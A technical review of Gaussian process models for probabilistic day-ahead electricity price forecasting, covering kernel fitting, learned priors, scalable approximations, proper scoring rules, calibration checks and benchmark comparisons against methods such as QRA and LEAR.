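More data do not always fix poor calibration. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, review theoretical work on RBF kernels with a length-scale fitted by marginal likelihood. That work shows that, for a large class of curves, the probability that the model's uncertainty region contains the true curve falls to zero as observations accumulate. Their own example shows that accurate predictions can come with poorly calibrated distributions, using a Matérn kernel fitted to 150 noise-free points of a standard test function. Because the example has no noise and the theory concerns whole curves, neither shows how far off a price interval would be.

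### Several optima and the wrong kernel

The marginal likelihood often has several peaks. A week of jagged prices might come from a slowly varying curve with a lot of noise or a quickly varying curve with little noise, and each explanation can have its own peak. An optimiser climbs to the peak nearest its starting point. The two models can give similar prediction intervals an hour ahead but very different ones a day ahead.

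*On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recommends fitting the logarithms of the hyperparameters, which gives the optimiser steeper slopes to follow and avoids some flat regions. Many forecasters also restart the optimiser from several points and keep the best result. Forecasters can also multiply the marginal likelihood by a prior distribution for the hyperparameters, which rules out implausible peaks. Johnson and colleagues consider this effective but warn that it is hard to find priors that work across different problems.

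They also note that maximising the likelihood does not show whether the kernel itself is wrong. The optimiser fits the best RBF curve to a series of jumps and reaches a maximum as usual. The forecaster therefore has to fit several kernels and compare them, and the comparison should resemble the real forecasting task.

In Kitagawa's analysis of annual sunspot numbers, which rise and fall roughly every 11 years, the locally periodic kernel had the highest marginal likelihood on 70 training observations and identified a cycle of 11.2 years. The plain RBF kernel did better on the held-out observations, with a log-likelihood of −86 against −114. But the held-out years lay between the training years, so the test measured how well each kernel fills gaps. The RBF kernel had a length-scale of two years, so its forecasts would have lost the cycle soon after the end of the data. A price forecaster should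 therefore test kernels on days that come after all the training data.

### A recipe with learned priors

Corani and colleagues wanted a GP that could forecast any business series without human help. At the time, programs that searched for the best kernel had to fit a large number of GPs for each series, and nobody had shown that they could match the best conventional methods. They therefore used the same sum for every series:

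periodic + linear + RBF + spectral mixture 1 + spectral mixture 2

The periodic part has a fixed period of one year. When a series has no trend or no yearly cycle, fitting gives that part a tiny variance or a very long length-scale, which effectively removes it. The spectral mixture parts model irregular trends, despite their wave-like form. At the typical values of τ the researchers found, 1.7 and 5 years, one full wave takes 11 or 31 years, which is longer than most of the series.

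This kernel has about a dozen hyperparameters, while many of the series have only 40 observations. To keep the values plausible, the researchers learned priors from 350 monthly series of business and economic data in the M3 forecasting competition. They scaled every series to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used a hierarchical model to estimate a common log-normal distribution for each hyperparameter across the 350 series. The resulting prior for the RBF length-scale has a median of 3 years and a 5% chance of exceeding 15.4 years. For each new series, the program maximised the marginal likelihood multiplied by the priors, starting from a single point. This usually took less than a second.

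They tested the model on 1,695 monthly and 959 quarterly series from the M1 and M3 competitions, leaving out the 350 used to set the priors. The forecasts covered 18 months or 8 quarters. They compared the model with automatic versions of exponential smoothing, which extrapolates weighted averages of past values, and ARIMA, which regresses a series on its own past values and errors. The table gives the median continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the whole predictive distribution and the actual value, so lower scores are better.

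| Series | GP with priors | GP without priors | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| M1 quarterly | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| M3 monthly | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| M3 quarterly | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The GP with priors had the best score in every row, and its lead over the two conventional methods was statistically significant in all but the last. Without priors, the same kernel scored worse than both methods in every row. On the M3 monthly series, the priors improved the score by 0.07, while the GP's resulting lead over ARIMA was only 0.02.

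Over-confidence seems to have been a large part of the problem, judging by the log-likelihood, which falls sharply when a value lies far outside a narrow forecast interval. On the M1 quarterly series, which were the shortest, the median log-likelihood per observation was −1.07 with priors and −2.66 without. The comparison somewhat favours the priors, because both versions were fitted from only one starting point. With several restarts, some of the fits without priors might not have stopped at a poor local maximum.

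The second test used electricity demand from 370 Portuguese customers. The researchers averaged the data to one value every 6 hours, trained on 250 days and forecast the next 10.5. They replaced the yearly cycle with a daily and a weekly one and kept the same priors. The GP had a median CRPS of 0.19, against 0.21 for Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, and 0.23 for TBATS, a form of exponential smoothing for series with several cycles. Both differences were significant.

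This is only partly encouraging for electricity prices. Demand has no price spikes, and 6-hour averages would hide most of them anyway. The priors would also need to change, because a disturbance in price data, such as a windless spell, fades within days, and a length-scale of three days is about four standard deviations below the centre of the prior for even the fastest non-periodic part. The data can override the prior, but perhaps only if the price series is long. A forecaster could learn more suitable priors by repeating the procedure with price series from several countries.

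### Learning the kernel itself

Automatic kernel search has become practical. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoGP, a program that builds kernels by adding or multiplying simple ones, or by switching from one to another at a certain date. It keeps a weighted collection of candidate kernels and processes the data in growing batches. After each batch, it gives more weight to candidates that predicted the new values well and makes random changes to the kernels. The forecast is a weighted average of the candidates' predictive distributions, so its interval widens when the candidates' forecasts differ. This reduces the over-confidence that comes from choosing a single best model.

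On all 1,428 monthly M3 series, AutoGP had lower errors than nine other methods, including exponential smoothing, ARIMA and two neural networks. Its point forecasts were more than 14% better and its 95% intervals more than 6% better. The researchers reported each method's best result over ten random runs, so a single run may do worse. AutoGP took about 35 seconds per series on a large server, compared with 13 for ARIMA. The researchers did not compare AutoGP with the fixed kernel of Corani and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the kernel search is worth the extra time.

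Newer results are similar. Saad and Walker applied AutoGP to eight monthly US economic series and compared it with X-13ARIMA-SEATS, the program that US statistical agencies use for seasonal adjustment. AutoGP's 12-month point forecasts had lower errors for six of the series, and its intervals had lower errors for seven.

Suwandi and colleagues had AI coding agents write new kernels as short programs. Most formulas are not valid kernels, because they imply a negative variance for some combination of heights. Between 22% and 58% of the AI-written kernels that passed numerical checks failed at other scales or dimensions. The researchers therefore let the agents write only components, which a fixed program assembled in ways that guarantee a valid kernel.

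This search produced the kernel that did well on the refrigerant gases. The agents had worked only with records of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, and on new stretches of those records a single fixed kernel matched AutoGP, which builds a new kernel for each stretch. A search took about 30 minutes, and the resulting kernel can be reused without searching again. A price forecaster needs much the same thing, one kernel that works for many markets and years. But neither of the 2026 studies included electricity prices, which are much less smooth than economic and atmospheric series.

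### The cost of long series

The cubic growth in computation matters even more for fitting than for forecasting, because the optimiser repeats the calculation for every set of hyperparameters it tries. Memory is also a limit, because the covariance matrix has n² entries. For a year of quarter-hourly prices, or 35,040 observations, it takes up almost 10 gigabytes.

The simplest solution is to use fewer prices. A window of 30 days of hourly prices has 720 observations and needs about 1/1,800 of the computation of a full year. However, it contains only four or five of each weekday and nothing from other seasons, so the model cannot learn how a cold, windless January evening affects the price. With less data to fit the hyperparameters, their priors also matter more. But a short window leaves out prices from market conditions that no longer apply, so forecasters may prefer one even when computing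 power is not a problem.

Another solution is to summarise the series with m inducing points, which are artificial observations whose positions and values the program chooses to represent the full data. This reduces the work from n³ to nm² and the memory from n² to nm (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2024, *Sparse Variational Student-t Processes for Heavy-tailed Modeling*). For a year of quarter-hourly prices and 500 inducing points, this is about 5,000 times less work.

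Using only 500 points loses detail. If time is the only input, 500 points in a year are 17.5 hours apart, and a model with an RBF kernel and a length-scale of a few hours would miss most evening peaks and treat them as noise. A periodic kernel loses much less detail, because one point at 8 pm helps predict every other evening.

The state-space form is exact for some kernels. With a Matérn-3/2 kernel, the curve's future depends on its past only through its current height and slope. A program can therefore go through the prices in order, predicting the next height and slope and correcting them with the next price, without keeping earlier prices. Computation then grows only in proportion to the number of prices.

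Nickisch, Solin and Grigorievskiy (2018) report in *State Space Gaussian Processes with Non-Gaussian Likelihood* that the state-space method is exact for the Matérn-1/2, 3/2 and 5/2 kernels, the linear kernel, and sums and products of these. The RBF and periodic kernels need an approximation that tracks more than two numbers, and each kernel added to a sum adds more. In *State Space representation of non-stationary Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2016) extended the method to a kernel whose behaviour changes over time.

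The main restriction is that time must be the only input to the kernel. Many energy models use other inputs, such as the eight in the demand example of Tan and colleagues. A price model that uses forecasts of demand and wind has to rely on a shorter window, inducing points or a large computer. The 12,260 observations in the demand example would need a covariance matrix of about 1.2 gigabytes, which an ordinary graphics card can now hold.

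## Scoring the forecast

One price is not enough to judge a prediction interval. A 90% interval should miss one price in ten, so a miss may be due to chance, and a hit may only mean that the interval was too wide. Forecasters therefore collect forecasts for many hours, check whether the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, and rank competing models by score.

### Checking calibration

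The simplest check is coverage, the share of prices that fall inside their forecast intervals. The average coverage error is the coverage minus the stated probability. The 90% intervals of Arpino and colleagues contained 85.75% of the prices, so their average coverage error is −4.25 percentage points.

Coverage measures only how often outcomes fall inside the forecast intervals. A forecaster could reach 90% coverage by giving an extremely wide interval on nine days out of ten and a tiny one on the tenth. Studies therefore usually report the intervals' average width along with their coverage.

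The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole distribution instead of one interval. It is the probability that the forecast gave to prices at or below the actual one:

u = F(y)

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast and y is the actual price. In the two-day example, the forecast for tomorrow had a mean of €81.6 and a standard deviation of €13.5. If the price turns out to be €95, u is 0.84. For a calibrated model, the values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram means too many prices fell in the tails and the distributions were too narrow. A hump in the middle means the distributions were too wide, and a slope means the forecasts were too high or too low on average.

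A flat histogram does not prove that each forecast was right. Hamill's forecaster, who picks at random from three wrong distributions, produces an almost flat one.

### Four scores

A score assigns each forecast a penalty based on the outcome, and the forecaster averages these penalties over the test period, so lower values are better. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, stress that comparisons should use proper scores. Under a proper score, forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe in, so they cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hiding uncertainty. All four scores below are proper.

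The pinball loss judges a single quantile. For a forecast q of the τ quantile, it is

τ(y − q) if the price y is above q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if the price is below q

For the 95% quantile, each euro by which the price exceeds the forecast adds €0.95 to the loss, and each euro by which it falls short adds €0.05. The effects of a small change in the forecast cancel on average when the price is below the forecast 95% of the time, so the expected loss is lowest at the true quantile.

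The Winkler score judges an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α:

(u − l) + (2/α) × distance from the price to the interval

The interval score is the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance by which the price falls outside it, which is zero if the price is inside. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each euro outside adds 40 to the score. Raising the upper end by €1 adds 1 to the width in every hour and takes 40 off the penalty when the price is at least €1 above the old upper end. This lowers the expected score only if the chance of such a price is more than 1 in 40, so the best upper end is the 97.5% quantile. The score therefore rewards narrow intervals as long as they keep their coverage.

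The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 for every x below the actual price and 1 from there on. It is the distribution function of a forecaster who knew the price in advance, and the CRPS measures the gap between that function and F. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. For a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, so it is in euros per MWh and can compare the two kinds of forecast. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ there is a closed form, with z = (y − μ)/σ:

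CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the density f that the forecast gave to the actual price. For a normal distribution it is

−log f(y) = log(σ√(2π)) + z²/2

The logarithmic score rewards placing as much probability as possible close to the outcome. Kitagawa's log-likelihoods for held-out data are the same score with the opposite sign, summed over the observations.

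Profit is not always a proper score. Hirsch and Ziel analyse a popular test in which a battery owner offers to buy in the cheapest hour at a high quantile of the forecast and to sell in the most expensive hour at a low quantile. In their simplified version, the trade goes ahead only if the market accepts both orders. If the forecast is normal and correct, and prices are independent, orders at the 80% and 20% quantiles are both accepted 64% of the time. Doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises this to 91%, and the extra trades can make the distorted forecast more profitable than the correct one.

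### Scoring an ordinary evening and a failed one

The table gives scores for two forecasts from the two-day example. One is the ordinary forecast, and the other follows a €360 spike, after which the price falls back to €60. Both have the same standard deviation.

| Measure | Forecast €81.6, price €95 | Forecast €268, price €60 |
|---|---|---|
| PIT value | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Pinball loss of the 5% quantile | 1.8 | 176.5 |
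| Pinball loss of the 95% quantile | 0.4 | 11.5 |
| Winkler score of the 95% interval | 53 | about 7,300 |
| CRPS | 8.1 | about 200 |
| Log score | 4.0 | 122 |

The left column shows what a good model should produce. If prices followed a normal distribution with this standard deviation, the CRPS would average 7.6. In the right column, the price is 15 standard deviations below the mean, and the CRPS is close to the €208 error of the point forecast. The distribution is so narrow that it scores little better than the point forecast alone would. Most of the Winkler score is the €181 distance between the price and the interval, multiplied by 40.

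Many price models produce a few quantiles instead of a full distribution, so researchers approximate their CRPS from the pinball losses. Agrawal and O'Sullivan use eleven quantiles from 5% to 95%. The failed forecast would score about 182 instead of 200 on this grid because it omits the outermost parts of the distribution. A fair comparison would compute the GP's score from the same quantiles used for the other models, even though its exact CRPS is available.

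### How much a large miss counts

For a normal forecast, the CRPS grows in proportion to the size of a large miss, while the log score grows with its square. With a standard deviation of €13.5:

| Distance from the mean to the price | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| €50 | 42 | 10 |
| €100 | 92 | 31 |
| €200 | 192 | 113 |

This difference can change which model scores better on a series with spikes. Suppose two models forecast the same mean for every hour of a year, one with a standard deviation of €13.5 and the other with €27. In ordinary hours the errors are normal with a standard deviation of €13.5, as the narrow model predicts, but in 52 hours the price is €200 above the forecast mean. The narrow model has the better average CRPS, 8.7 against 9.9, but the worse average log score, 4.67 against 4.50. The log score favours the wide model if the year has more than about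 34 such hours, and the CRPS does so only above about 1,200.

Both rankings are valid, because the wide model describes ordinary hours badly and the narrow one assigns almost no probability to the spikes. A retailer whose losses are proportional to the error may care more about the CRPS, while a bank that must hold capital against extreme losses may prefer a score that penalizes overconfidence.

The quadratic growth comes from the thin tails of the normal distribution. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, point out that the log score grows only linearly for a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. A few hours with large errors can therefore give a standard GP a much worse log score than a heavy-tailed model, even when their CRPS values are close.

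A single outlier can distort either the CRPS or the log score. Bolin and Wallin compare two models on two observations. One model is far more precise about the first observation, with a CRPS of 0.002 against 0.02 for the other. Both miss the second observation by more than five standard deviations, and their CRPS values there are 4.05 and 3.92. The less precise model has the better average under both scores, although its advantage on the outlier is slight.

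They also show that the CRPS gives more weight to volatile periods, because the same relative error adds more to the score when the standard deviation is larger. In 500 simulated series with changing volatility, the average CRPS identified the correct model considerably less often than the log score. To remove this effect, they propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the error by the predicted spread. For prices, the weighting makes some sense, since a 20% error on a €500 evening costs more than one on a €50 night. But it also makes the average CRPS over a year depend heavily on a few expensive weeks.

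### Extreme hours

Average coverage has the opposite weakness because it counts every hour equally. British day-ahead prices exceeded £200/MWh in 52 of the 8,760 hours of 2025. Missing all 52 would lower a model's coverage for the year by only 0.6 percentage points, and a 90% interval should miss 876 hours anyway. In a PIT histogram with ten bars, 52 extra prices in the last bar would raise it by about 6%, which is easy to overlook.

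Calculating coverage separately for each price level, such as negative prices, ordinary prices and prices above £200, shows where a model fails. The results are hard to interpret, though, because the forecaster can only sort the hours by price level after seeing the prices.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. It draws μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ and reports the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster ignores μ and always reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The extremist knows μ but adds 2.5 to it in every forecast.

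| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst over all outcomes but beats the perfect forecaster on the highest 5% of outcomes, and the log score gives the same order. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, forecasters benefit from predicting disaster every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that false alarms don't count against them, since nobody evaluates the forecast when the extreme event doesn't happen.

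The same bias affects coverage. In this simulation, the perfect forecaster's 90% intervals contain 90% of all outcomes but only about half of the highest 5%. The extremist's intervals contain about 65% of the highest 5% but only 8% of all outcomes. A model that covers half of the price spikes may therefore be doing as well as the available information allows, and 90% is the wrong target for hours chosen by their actual price. Agrawal and O'Sullivan fixed their price thresholds before looking at the test year, which prevents them from choosing flattering thresholds but doesn't remove this bias. Coverage by price level is still useful for comparing models if each model's overall coverage and score are reported with it.

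Two other approaches avoid the bias. A forecaster can sort the hours by something known before the auction, such as the forecast of residual load or the model's own predicted price. A calibrated model that uses this information should then reach 90% in every group. The other approach is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which integrates only over prices above a threshold r:

∫ from r to ∞ of (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

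This score includes hours without a spike, so a forecaster who always predicts a spike is penalized for false alarms. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster again ranks first, but its score of 0.018 is barely better than the unconditional forecaster's 0.019. Lerch and colleagues also found that significance tests using weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the superior forecast than tests using ordinary scores.

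### Proper scores and poor calibration

Many models are trained by minimising a proper score. In *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (June 2026), Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer tested whether this makes them calibrated, using hourly European prices and forecasting 24 hours from the previous 168. One group of models turned a neural network's point forecasts into quantiles. The other consisted of normalizing flows, neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one.

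Calibration was measured by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap, across quantile levels, between a quantile's stated probability and the share of prices that fell below it.

| Model | Training objective | CRPS | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with quantiles | Pinball loss | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Neural network with quantiles | Loss designed for calibration | 21.74 | 0.273 |
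| Normalizing flow | Log score | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Normalizing flow | CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Normalizing flow | Energy score (CRPS for a whole day) | 25.08 | 0.156 |

Even the best model's quantiles were off by almost 11 percentage points on average, and the PIT histograms of both groups showed bias or overconfidence. The model trained with the loss designed for calibration, which combines a coverage check with a width penalty, had the worst calibration in the table but a lower CRPS than every flow. A good CRPS rank therefore does not guarantee good calibration.

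The two-page study cannot show why the models were miscalibrated. The researchers used one loss to train a separate linear regression for each hour and quantile, and the other to train a small neural network, so the difference in their results may have little to do with the loss. They set the balance between calibration and interval width to one half without tuning it. They did not test a GP or report coverage for 90% intervals.

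*Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models* (Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues, 2026), a longer companion paper, reports the same 16.87 for the model trained with pinball loss. The data are German-Luxembourg prices, with training up to the end of 2022 and testing in 2024. Each result comes from a single training run. A naive forecast made up of the prices at the same hour on the last 28 days had a CRPS of 19.90, better than any flow trained on this market alone, so the flows are weak evidence about proper scores.

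The shorter paper concludes that proper scores often favour sharpness at the expense of reliability. The companion paper's explanation is more convincing. A proper score is lowest on average for the true distribution, but a model trained on limited data may not learn that distribution, and prices behaved differently in 2024 than during the 2022 energy crisis. The same applies to a GP fitted by marginal likelihood, so its calibration also needs checking on new data.

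### Testing on new days

Forecasters usually evaluate a model with a rolling-origin test. They fit the model to a window of past prices, forecast the next day, move the window forward by one day and repeat until the test period ends. The model may use only inputs that were available before the auction closed, so it may use the day-ahead forecast of wind power but not the wind power actually produced.

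*Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) refits every model daily on the last 364 days (52 weeks). An exact GP would need 365 fits a year, each on almost 35,000 quarter-hourly prices. Refitting the hyperparameters once a week takes less computation, and the GP can still condition on the newest prices every day.

*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) recommends a test period of at least a year, because a few weeks leave out holidays and most seasons. Many of the studies it reviews used four weeks or less, and one used a single day.

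Even over a year, the better average score may be due to luck. The Diebold-Mariano test compares the scores of two models day by day. If d is the average difference and s² is the estimated variance of the daily differences, allowing for correlation between days, the test statistic over n days is

t = √n × d / s

If the models are equally good, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose one model's daily CRPS is lower by €0.30 on average over 365 days, and the differences have a standard deviation of €3. Then t is 1.91, just short of significance. If good and bad days come in runs, and this raises the variance estimate by 50%, t falls to 1.56. A few days with price spikes can also lower t by raising the variance of the differences.

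Forecasters usually apply the test to daily totals or averages, because the auction sets all of a day's prices at once and errors in neighbouring hours are strongly correlated. Treating a year's 8,760 hours as independent would make small differences look significant. The merit-order study also runs a separate test for each of the 24 hours.

There is no fixed rule for how many days of correlation to allow for. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses seven, to cover the weekly cycle, with a test period of 730 days. For a year of data, Lettner and colleagues' formula gives four days, and Agrawal and O'Sullivan's gives ten. A borderline result may depend on this choice.

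*Short- to Mid-term Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Futures* (2018) argues that the test requires a rolling window of constant length. If the window keeps growing, the models learn from more data over the test period, so the expected difference between them may change.

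## Using the model as a benchmark for electricity prices

A CRPS of €14/MWh may be excellent in a crisis year and poor in a calm one. Researchers therefore test a new forecaster and a benchmark on the same days and report how much the new one improves on the benchmark's score. A benchmark should be easy to reproduce and hard to beat. How hard a Gaussian process is to beat depends largely on how carefully researchers set it up.

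### Why researchers choose it

A GP is useful as a benchmark mainly because it gives a full distribution in closed form. The forecaster can calculate every quantile, interval and score from the mean and variance, without simulations or a second model. Arpino and colleagues preferred a GP to a Bayesian neural network, which puts a probability distribution on the network's weights, partly because the network's predictive distribution has to be approximated. They also point out that a normal distribution assumes as little as possible beyond its mean and covariances. This is true in the sense that it has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of all distributions with the same mean and covariances. But it still gives extreme prices a very low probability, so it isn't a cautious choice for a market with spikes.

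A GP also has few parameters. The final model of Arpino and colleagues has 12 hyperparameters for all 24 hours of the day. A standard linear model for electricity prices can have almost 6,000 coefficients, although the fitting method sets many of them to zero. Tan and colleagues list good performance on small datasets as one of the main advantages of GPs, which is useful after a change in market rules. For example, two weeks after the European auctions switched to quarter-hours, a forecaster had only 1,344 quarter-hourly prices.

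Gaussian process software is free and easy to find. Tan and colleagues compare eight packages, seven of them for Python, and five can use a graphics card. If the kernel is a sum, researchers can inspect each part of a forecast separately.

### The usual benchmarks for prices

Despite these advantages, few researchers who forecast electricity prices use a GP as a benchmark. They usually compare new methods with LEAR, a neural network or quantile regression averaging (QRA).

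LEAR is a linear regression with a separate equation for each hour of the day. In the version that Das and colleagues used, each equation has 247 inputs. The inputs are all 24 hourly prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier, the forecasts of residual load and renewable output for the day being predicted, the day before and a week before, and seven indicators for the day of the week. The lasso, a fitting method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, removes inputs that contribute little. Lago and colleagues published free code for LEAR and for a neural network that predicts all 24 hours at once. In their standard form, both models give only point forecasts.

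Quantile regression averaging (QRA) turns point forecasts into quantiles. The forecaster runs several point models and then, for each quantile level, finds the weights on the models' forecasts that minimise the pinball loss over past days. QRA became popular after the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014), which included a section on electricity prices. Weron (2015), in *Advances in probabilistic forecasting*, credits QRA with first and second place there.

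The review by O'Connor and colleagues shows how rare GPs are by comparison. Its tables include 49 studies of probabilistic price forecasting from 2022 to 2025. More than a third use QRA, while six use Bayesian methods, the category that includes GPs. Judging from the review's descriptions, none of the six uses an ordinary GP. The tables omit the GP study by Das and colleagues, but the overall picture is probably right. The pattern seems to have continued in 2026. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026), which examines whether large pretrained models can replace those built for a single market, cites work on regularised regression, neural networks and QRA.

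GPs have been used to forecast electricity demand for longer than electricity prices. Arpino and colleagues trace their use for demand to a 2005 paper by Mori and Ohmi. For prices, they cite a 2015 study by Mori and Nakano that forecast one hour ahead, and another from the same year that used related kernel methods to forecast two hours ahead. Neither horizon is long enough for the day-ahead auction.

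*A Machine Learning approach to Risk Minimisation in Electricity Markets* (Poh, Roberts and Tegnér, 2019) uses a GP for a different purpose. It considers a British retailer that sells electricity at a fixed price without knowing the future market price or how much its customers will use. Suppose the retailer has bought 10 MWh in advance at €100/MWh and resells it at the same price. If customers use 12 MWh and the market price is €200/MWh, the retailer loses €200 on the extra 2 MWh. Losses like this are common because prices tend to be high when demand is high.

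To allow for this, the model treats price and demand as two related curves. It multiplies an ordinary kernel by a two-by-two table that sets how strongly they move together, and it uses inducing points to keep the computation manageable. The researchers then chose how much electricity to buy in advance by minimising an expected loss. This did better than the common industry practice of buying the expected demand. But they compared buying strategies, so the result doesn't show whether the GP's price distributions were better than another forecaster's.

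### A worked case: the GEFCom2014 prices

The most detailed GP study of day-ahead prices is the 2021 preprint by Arpino and colleagues. It uses the competition's hourly prices for one zone of an unnamed power grid, along with forecasts of electricity demand (load) for that zone and the whole system. The test year runs from 18 December 2012 to 17 December 2013.

The researchers first took the logarithm of the prices and of both loads. A normal distribution for the logarithm of the price gives a skewed distribution for the price itself. For example, if the median forecast is 50 and the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is 0.2, the 90% interval runs from 36 to 69, extending further above the median than below it. This suits prices with occasional upward spikes. However, zero and negative prices have no logarithm, so the same model would not work in a market like Spain's, where prices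 are often negative.

They then built the kernel. Prices in a two-week sample had positive correlations at multiples of 24 hours and negative ones halfway between, and both weakened as the time between prices grew. This suggested locally periodic kernels with periods of 24 and 12 hours. For changes that do not repeat, they added a rational quadratic kernel, which behaves like a sum of many RBF kernels with different length-scales. An RBF kernel on the two loads describes how the price depends on demand. Another kernel, meant to capture remaining irregularities, returned almost immediately to zero in the forecasts, so they replaced it with noise of fixed variance.

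The table shows the size of each part in one typical fit. The last column gives the variance as a percentage rise in price for a curve one standard deviation above its mean.

| Part of the model | Variance of the log price | Rise in price at one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel on the two loads | 2.29 | about 350% |
| Locally periodic, 24 hours | 0.093 | 36% |
| Noise | 0.005 | 7% |
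| Rational quadratic | 0.0023 | 5% |
| Locally periodic, 12 hours | 0.0006 | 2% |

The load part accounts for almost all of the variance, but the variance describes how far the curve could move over every possible level of load. The loads in any two weeks cover only a small part of that range, so load doesn't necessarily explain almost all of the movement in prices. Still, load was clearly the most useful input. On one example stretch of data, the researchers scored the forecasts for held-out hours as they added parts to the kernel, with lower scores being better. The score was −18.2 with the 24-hour kernel alone, improved to −21.1 with the 12-hour kernel, and worsened to −16.6 with the rational quadratic kernel. Adding the loads improved it to −27.9.

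The length-scales measure how fast the daily pattern changes. In the same fit they were 2,475 hours for the 24-hour kernel and 448 hours for the 12-hour kernel. Under the paper's formula, the correlation with the value two weeks earlier is 0.98 for the 24-hour part of the price and 0.57 for the 12-hour part. In the model, the main shape of the day is therefore practically fixed over two weeks, while the finer pattern drifts.

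The researchers compared training windows of 7, 14 and 28 days on randomly chosen dates, and 14 days gave the best results. A 14-day window has only 336 prices and two of each day of the week. The kernel has no weekly cycle, so the model can account for lower weekend prices mainly through the load forecasts.

For each of the 365 test days, they refitted the hyperparameters to the previous 14 days and forecast the next 24 hours. They compared the results with the best scores in *Recent advances in electricity price forecasting*, a 2018 review by Nowotarski and Weron.

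| Measure | GP | Best rival | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pinball loss, 99 quantiles | 2.28 | 2.63 | QRA |
| Winkler score, 50% interval | 20.4 | 23.1 | QRA |
| Winkler score, 90% interval | 44.9 | 50.7 | QRA |
| Coverage error, 50% interval | −0.34 points | 0.08 points | Autoregression |
| Coverage error, 90% interval | −4.25 points | −2.56 points | Autoregression |

The GP's pinball loss was 14% lower than the best rival's, and its two Winkler scores were 11% to 12% lower. But its 90% intervals missed about 1,250 prices during the year, when they should have missed 876. The fixed noise variance may have contributed. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7% of the price in every window, so when prices became more erratic, only the other parts of the model could widen the intervals. The preprint's appendix describes the noise variance as a fitted parameter, but the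 final model fixes it at 0.005.

### Whether the rivals had the same chances

Arpino and colleagues copied the competing models' scores from the 2018 review instead of running those models themselves. They describe the 365 days as the test set for all the models, but the comparison is valid only if the review used exactly the same days. A test period with a few more or fewer price spikes could easily change a Winkler score by 10%.

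It is also unclear whether the models had comparable inputs. The autoregressive models use some outside information, but the preprint doesn't list it, and a model with only one of the two load series would have been at a disadvantage. The preprint also describes its own load inputs as forecasts made "one hour ahead". Bidders don't have such forecasts when they submit bids for the next day, so using them would give the GP an unfair advantage. The phrase may be a mistake, because *Advances in forecasting of electricity prices* (Weron, 2016) describes the competition data as including forecasts of zonal and system load, without saying they were made one hour ahead.

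Some of the rival models were trained on as few as 13 days of data and others on as many as 365. This could be fair, since different models work best with different amounts of data. But the GP's training window was chosen by searching over three lengths, and it is unclear whether the rival models' windows were also chosen by a search.

Without the rivals' daily scores, we also can't run a Diebold-Mariano test to check whether the GP's lead is statistically significant. We can't tell whether the GP won because its forecasts were centered closer to the actual price or because their widths were better, either, since the comparison gives mean squared error only for the GP.

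The results are therefore promising but weak evidence that a GP can beat QRA. They show that a GP with a suitable kernel and load forecasts can reach scores in the same range as the strongest methods of 2018. Checking them would require rerunning everything, because the preprint has a placeholder instead of a link to the code. Arpino and colleagues list the paper as "in preparation" on their page.

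### German prices from 2021 to 2023

Das and colleagues ran their benchmarks on the same test days as their GP, which makes their comparison of point forecasts more reliable. They forecast German day-ahead prices for three years, including the energy crisis of 2022, and compared the GP with LEAR and the neural network from Lago and colleagues' library. The GP received the same 247 inputs as LEAR, plus the number of the day. Its kernel was the sum of an RBF and a rational quadratic kernel. They fitted a separate GP for each hour to the previous 365 days.

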